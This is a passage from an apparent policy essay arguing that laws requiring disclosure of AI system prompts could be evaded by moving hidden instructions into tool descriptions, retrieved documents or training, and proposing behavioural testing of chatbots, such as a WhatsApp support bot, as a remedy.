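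A company could get around such a law more cheaply, without training a model, by moving the instruction from the system prompt to a tool description, a reminder or a document that the model retrieves. WhatsApp's notes were in help pages, although nothing suggests that the company put them there to avoid a disclosure rule. A law that covered only the text a company labels as its system prompt would not apply to much of the hidden context.

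Current American and European approaches somewhat reduce the incentive to move hidden instructions from the prompt into training, because they cover more than the prompt. US agencies may ask vendors about training and evaluation, and the European specification covers a model's intended principles and refusals, wherever they come from. Both approaches still depend largely on what the company chooses to reveal. A law that covered only prompts would probably most tempt model makers that have something to hide and the means to train it into the model.

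Testing behaviour would reduce the incentive to move an instruction. In the WhatsApp case, a tester could pose as a European user who has lost a phone, ask the support chatbot where to complain, and count how often it names the regulator. This test would work equally well whether the instruction was in the system prompt, a help page or the weights.
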